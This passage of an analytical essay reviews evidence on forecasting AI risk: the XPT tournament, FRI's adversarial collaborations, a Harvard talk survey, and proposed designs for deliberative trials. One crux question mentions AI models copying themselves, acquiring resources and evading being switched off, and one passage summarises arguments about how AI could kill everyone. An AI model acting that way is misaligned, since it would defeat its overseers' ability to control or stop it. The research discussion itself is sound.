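Follow-up studies make it harder to give one figure for the benefit. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 adults from Berkeley into 26 teams of three, 14 of which could use one of four language models. It concluded that people's own abilities predicted accuracy and the models' benchmark scores did not. But only three or four teams had each model, which is too few to rule out a difference between models. The study also sorted people by how they used the AI, for example accepting its answer or checking their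 own guess against it. People chose these approaches themselves, so any difference in accuracy might reflect their ability rather than their approach.

Adding AI doesn't always help specialists either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets in which people, AI systems or both traded on whether published findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. The human-only market had the smallest error in some fields, but the AI-only and mixed markets both beat it in another.

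### Whether skilled generalists beat experts

The best-known claim in favor of generalists is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. It became public in 2013, when someone leaked it to David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist. The intelligence agencies never denied it, but much of the data is classified, so outsiders can't check the comparison properly.

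Critics argue that part of the Good Judgment Project's 30% advantage over the analysts may reflect how each side combined its forecasts, rather than how good its forecasters were. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the probability. Few people can trade in a classified market, and markets with little trading seem to be less accurate than carefully combined individual forecasts. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts with an elaborate algorithm.

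The analysts may not have been experts on the questions, either. For example, a specialist in Horn of Africa politics could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Secret information may also be less of an advantage than it sounds, since experiments have found that people give it too much weight just because it is secret.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) summarises better evidence against experts, from Tetlock's earlier research. In 1988, Tetlock asked professionals to forecast political events up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. This shows that expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, but generalists might have done no better that far ahead.

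Mellers and colleagues found that people who knew more about politics made more accurate political forecasts. The project's best forecasters were therefore generalists who had learned a good deal about politics, and they wouldn't automatically have the same advantage in forecasting AI. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks. These results support the claim that skilled generalists can match experts on short-range questions, but not that they generally beat them.

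### How far the methods carry over to AI

The Good Judgment Project's questions had three features that make forecasting easier to improve. Their horizons were short, and the longest stayed open for 418 days. Forecasters received scores as questions closed, though they often waited months for them. Most questions asked about events that were similar enough to past events to suggest a base rate. AI questions vary widely in how far they share these features.

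| | Short horizon | Regular feedback | Usable base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score next year | Yes | Yes | Partly, from past scores |
| The arrival of human-level AI | Unknown | Only on smaller milestones | Weak |
| Human extinction from AI | No, if the date is 2100 | No | No |

A benchmark question for next year is similar enough to the project's questions that training and teamwork should help. Forecasters can extend the trend in past scores, which has worked before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 1995 AI textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. But forecasters who have learned to start from how rarely things change will use the wrong comparison for a benchmark that improves quickly and guess too low, as the XPT's superforecasters did.

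The forecast horizon for human-level AI is unknown because people are trying to forecast its arrival date. They can get feedback on earlier milestones, but someone who predicts these well may still misjudge how much work remains. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no measure exists of progress towards such a broad goal, so forecasters have no obvious trend to extend. Discussion could still show that people interpret the definition differently, and the IDEA protocol's private second estimate would let them correct a misunderstanding without having to agree on a date.

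Extinction has none of the three features, and even a good method can score badly on a single rare event. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which the project counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Over hundreds of questions, the trained teams' approach still produced better forecasts. Researchers cannot judge a method over hundreds of extinctions, or use past ones to decide how far an algorithm should push a combined forecast towards 0%.

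## What happened when people deliberated about AI

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts argued about AI risk for four months and finished nearly as far apart as they began. The organisers had expected argument to lead participants to revise their forecasts and eventually converge, according to a post Avital Morris wrote with FRI about its next steps. They had some reason to expect this, because the tournament used several methods that had worked on geopolitical questions, including teams, written reasons and rewards for accuracy.

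### How the XPT organised the debate

All participants had to forecast the chances of extinction and of lesser catastrophes from AI and other causes, for dates up to 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and some answered all 45. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger describes four stages.

| Stage | Whom participants worked with | What was new to them |
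|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | They had not yet seen any other participant's forecasts |
| 2 | People like themselves: superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts from every field | Their teammates' forecasts and reasons |
| 3 | A combined team of superforecasters and experts | The other side's forecasts and reasons |
| 4 | The combined team | Other teams' forecasts |

AI specialists spent the second stage with specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and climate, few of whom probably knew much about AI. They met the superforecasters only in the third stage, after the two groups had discussed the questions separately. Those separate discussions may have polarized each group.

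Participants gave both numbers and reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words on an online platform. FRI did not require anyone to join a call, and nobody was assigned to notice when two people were stuck and help them find the point on which they differed.

For questions ending in 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside to pay participants for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. For 2100, it used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say but not for their own forecasts. The extinction figures usually quoted from the XPT are these unpaid forecasts. To encourage good arguments, FRI also gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates had voted most useful, but a teammate can find a comment useful without changing her forecast.

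### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows the median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 that Karger reported in the interview, and the gap between the groups calculated in two ways.

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

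The gap halved in percentage points but fell by only a third as a ratio. The change was statistically significant, but Karger puts little weight on that, because the test treats the forecasts as independent and much else was going on at the time. He saw some convergence on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but very little on the short-term questions. In the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

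The superforecasters' median fell by about a quarter, away from the experts' figure, so all of the narrowing came from the experts. If the two sides had persuaded each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, but other explanations are possible. Karger suggests that news of growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts during the tournament. Many experts also dropped out, and if the most worried were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

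AI experts and superforecasters also still differed widely on less extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance.

These results don't show whether the debate made anyone more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups similarly accurate on the resolved questions. To measure the effect of the arguments, researchers would have to score each person's first and last forecasts on the same questions. Even if the last forecasts were more accurate, the arguments might not be the reason, because participants made those forecasts months later, with more news and less time left before the outcome. The XPT had no comparison group that spent those months revising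 forecasts alone.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues find the stalemate less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than if they were weighing evidence methodically. This explanation also assumes that people do this more freely when a wrong forecast won't soon embarrass them. Nobody can hold forecasters to a prediction for 2100 the way they can to one about next year's benchmark scores.

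Participants who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, as we would expect if people's forecasts are less constrained when the events are further away. Those participants also overestimated how much AI risk other people would forecast, which suggests they thought their view was more widely shared than it was.

Both patterns have explanations other than confirmation bias. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate ought to agree with a sceptic about the next two years but disagree about the next eighty. Karger makes a similar point in the interview, saying that it is hard to tell near the start of a curve whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially. People could overestimate others' concern because they spend time with worried colleagues, even if they search for evidence without bias. Confirmation bias is a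 plausible explanation for the XPT results, but the tournament did not test it directly, for example by randomly giving some participants quick feedback and others none.

Tiredness may also have played a part. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one reader cites dropout rates from the full report of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Several participants describe the process as tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and recalls forgetting the details by the time teammates replied, which often took more than a week. That participant's team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, whose notes often seemed hastily written. Another participant wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls and doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects.

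These are the recollections of a few people who were trying to explain the lack of convergence. In the debate they describe, many arguments probably never reached the people they were meant for. But FRI says that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If fatigue were the main cause of the lack of convergence, the people who kept reading and replying should have changed their views more than the rest.

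The quality of the arguments varied. Karger recalls experts who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Such exchanges made no progress. In other exchanges, someone would point out a fact to a person who had missed it, and who would then revise their forecast.

The facts available in 2022 could not settle most of the arguments about human extinction from AI, and a reader could understand these arguments without knowing how much to change her forecast. Sceptics doubted that an AI system could manage the logistics of killing everyone, even in very remote places, and thought that humans would defend themselves and refuse to hand over critical systems. Worried participants replied that there were many possible methods, that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and that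 people would give AI control of important systems because it would be so much more efficient.

People can also agree about the evidence and remain far apart because they started with different estimates. Suppose an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% hear a new argument, and both judge that it doubles the odds of extinction. The expert should move to about 5.8% and the superforecaster to about 0.76%. Both would have responded rationally, but the ratio between their estimates would barely change and the gap in percentage points would almost double. An argument would have to address the reasons their initial estimates differed to bring them closer together.

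Part of the disagreement between the two groups was not specific to AI. According to FRI's announcement, participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks, which suggests a general belief about how fragile the world is. But both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Forecasters could start from scientists' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they had to choose their own starting point for AI.

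### A longer argument between 22 people

FRI suspected the format might have caused the stalemate, so it began to develop more structured debates called adversarial collaborations. Morris describes two requirements. Each side must show that it understands the other's argument before rebutting it, for instance by passing an "ideological Turing test", which means stating the opposing case well enough to be mistaken for someone who believes it. The two sides must also agree in advance on "cruxes", questions about the nearer future whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk.

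In the interview, Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but the two groups' views hardly converged.

The groups represented extremes of opinion, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how divided experts in general are. But their selection makes the lack of movement more striking. People chosen for their extreme answers usually give somewhat less extreme ones when asked again, so a little convergence would have been likely even without any discussion.

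One of several explanations FRI considered was that the two sides had not engaged properly, which was also a common criticism of the XPT. Karger thinks the project rules this out because by the end people largely understood each other's arguments, though he invites readers to judge the exchanges for themselves. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would show who was right. FRI asked participants to forecast many short-range questions and to say how each answer would change their view of the risk. Even the answer to the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

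One of the cruxes shows why the figure is so small. It asked whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Karger says that a yes would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening. Their current estimate has to equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

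0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*)

This gives *x* ≈ 0.091%. The sceptics were therefore 99% confident that the answer would lower their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A question can be nearly useless for settling a dispute even if one answer would greatly change someone's beliefs, because she is almost sure that she won't get that answer.

The concerned group had other cruxes, including whether major powers would, before 2030, fight a war lasting at least a year. Karger suggests the group thought such a war would probably speed up investment in AI and so increase several kinds of risk.

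The evidence better fitted the remaining explanations, which were that the groups had different long-run expectations and different views of the world beyond AI, such as how well governments and regulators respond to danger. But both groups thought AI systems would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Both groups also saw substantial danger over the next 1,000 years, with the concerned group putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics putting it at 30%.

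These outcomes included extinction and cases in which AI caused the human population to fall by at least half and wellbeing to drop sharply. The broader definition explains some, but not all, of the jump from the sceptics' 0.1%. The sceptics seem to have expected a long delay between the arrival of very capable AI and any disaster. Karger says the groups may also have pictured systems of quite different ability when they read the same definition.

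A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran after the XPT provides slight evidence of the same pattern. The Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI counted as having arrived if cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the economy to a similar degree. The medians are based on answers from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
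|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

When both groups assume that AGI arrives and look a century further ahead, the experts' estimate is only about twice the superforecasters'. The follow-up survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may have been about when it would become dangerous.

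People who disagree about the date can still agree about what to do now. FRI asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the danger differed widely. Asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers. Karger wonders whether studies like his have concentrated on the wrong thing, and whether the same people would have readily agreed about policies such as making AI developers liable for harm. A debate that doesn't change the forecasts could still be worth holding if it reveals such agreement.

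### An audience before and after a talk

Everyone in these two projects was a specialist, a practised forecaster, or someone with a settled view of AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a more ordinary, though not typical, audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that advanced AI would lead to human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

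Before and after the event, attendees answered a survey on their phones about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. If we take the middle of each range as the answer, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is a better guide to the size of the shift because the median could move only in whole steps of 20 percentage points.

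The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject, which they reported after the event. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
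| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers probably moved furthest because they had the most to learn. People who know the arguments well have already taken them into account, which may also help explain why XPT participants with established views moved so little. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people changing their answers. Kestin and Soares speculate that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values, but two people are far too few to support that.

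The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice, or of sitting in a room with a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd. Some people may have felt they should give a higher answer, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the least impressed people left early, the matched sample would overstate the shift. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and was already worried. When Grace's team asked AI researchers a very similar question in 2023, without the assumption about interference, their median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. One of them was also the speaker, and so had an interest in the event appearing persuasive.

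The study's statistical tests rule out chance as an explanation for the upward movement in these respondents' estimates. They can't show that such events generally raise estimates, because all the respondents attended the same talk.

Even a perfect experiment on persuasion would not show whether the audience's new estimates were more accurate. If an equally skilled sceptic addressed a similar audience the following week and the average estimate fell by six points, each talk would have moved people towards the speaker's opinion, and at least one must have moved them away from the truth. We could tell which only if we already knew the size of the risk. Movement towards expert opinion would not prove greater accuracy either, and this audience started far above the researchers' median and then moved further from it.

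The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among those with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. They may be right, but the students in Zurich also became more confident, with little or no gain in accuracy.

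A randomised version could answer more of these questions. Organisers could randomly assign people to hear a worried speaker, a sceptical speaker, or a talk on another subject, then ask everyone about extinction and about AI milestones due within a year. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much the speaker's view influences estimates, and the milestone questions would show whether either talk made people better forecasters. The answer options would also need narrower ranges at the low end. With the ranges used at Harvard, the final medians of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, 0.38% and 3%, would both fall under "under 5%".

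### People who had already thought about the risk

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI seemed to give higher probabilities of extinction or a comparable disaster. This result seems relevant if deliberation includes thinking hard about a subject alone. A reader might conclude that the more people think about AI risk, the more dangerous they find it.

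The survey can't establish that thinking more about AI risk raises researchers' estimates, because the researchers decided for themselves how much to think about it. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second then read further, and nobody changes their mind. The readers would give an average of 12% and the non-readers 4.2%, so reading would appear to nearly triple the estimate even though it had no effect.

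Studies that follow the same people over time would be more informative, but the little evidence there is doesn't suggest that reflection reliably makes people more worried. Both groups in the XPT spent months on the question, and both finished with lower median estimates of the risk of human extinction caused by AI than they had started with. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who knew little about them. Neither finding is strong, because participants dropped out of the XPT and the Harvard audience was unusual.

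Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are unlikely to lower their estimates as sharply as the graduates did in the XPT's "1 in X" survey, partly because those who have thought most about the risk give higher numbers. This inference is weak, because a researcher can spend years thinking about how AI might go wrong without practising how to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

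### What a test with the public would require

Members of the public took part in the XPT only as survey respondents, and the Harvard audience spent about an hour on AI, mostly listening. Neither study randomly assigned lay people to extended deliberation and then scored their forecasts against events and against experts' forecasts. A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, in which ordinary people read briefing papers, question specialists and discuss a subject at length, would suit such a test. The organisers would have to collect probabilities and numerical estimates as well as opinions, because opinions such as support for regulation can't be scored against events.

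The comparison groups would matter as much as the discussion. People who read the briefing papers and then discuss them might improve only because of the reading, so some participants should read the same papers and revise their forecasts alone. Others should revise without reading anything. Superforecasters and AI specialists should answer the same questions at the same time. The analysts would need to compare the groups' average forecasts as well as individual scores.

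Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 400 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest but useful improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. They would need more if participants deliberate in groups, because people who have talked to each other give similar answers, so each person adds less information. If people meet in groups of ten and 5% of the variation in accuracy lies between groups, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.05), or 1.45, to about 580 people in 58 groups.

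Choosing the questions would be harder than recruiting participants. If all the questions were about benchmark scores and AI improved quickly that year, any discussion that raised people's forecasts would look like a success. The organisers could reduce this problem by also asking about adoption, regulation, accidents and spending, so that a group could not score well just by becoming more excited about AI or more afraid of it.
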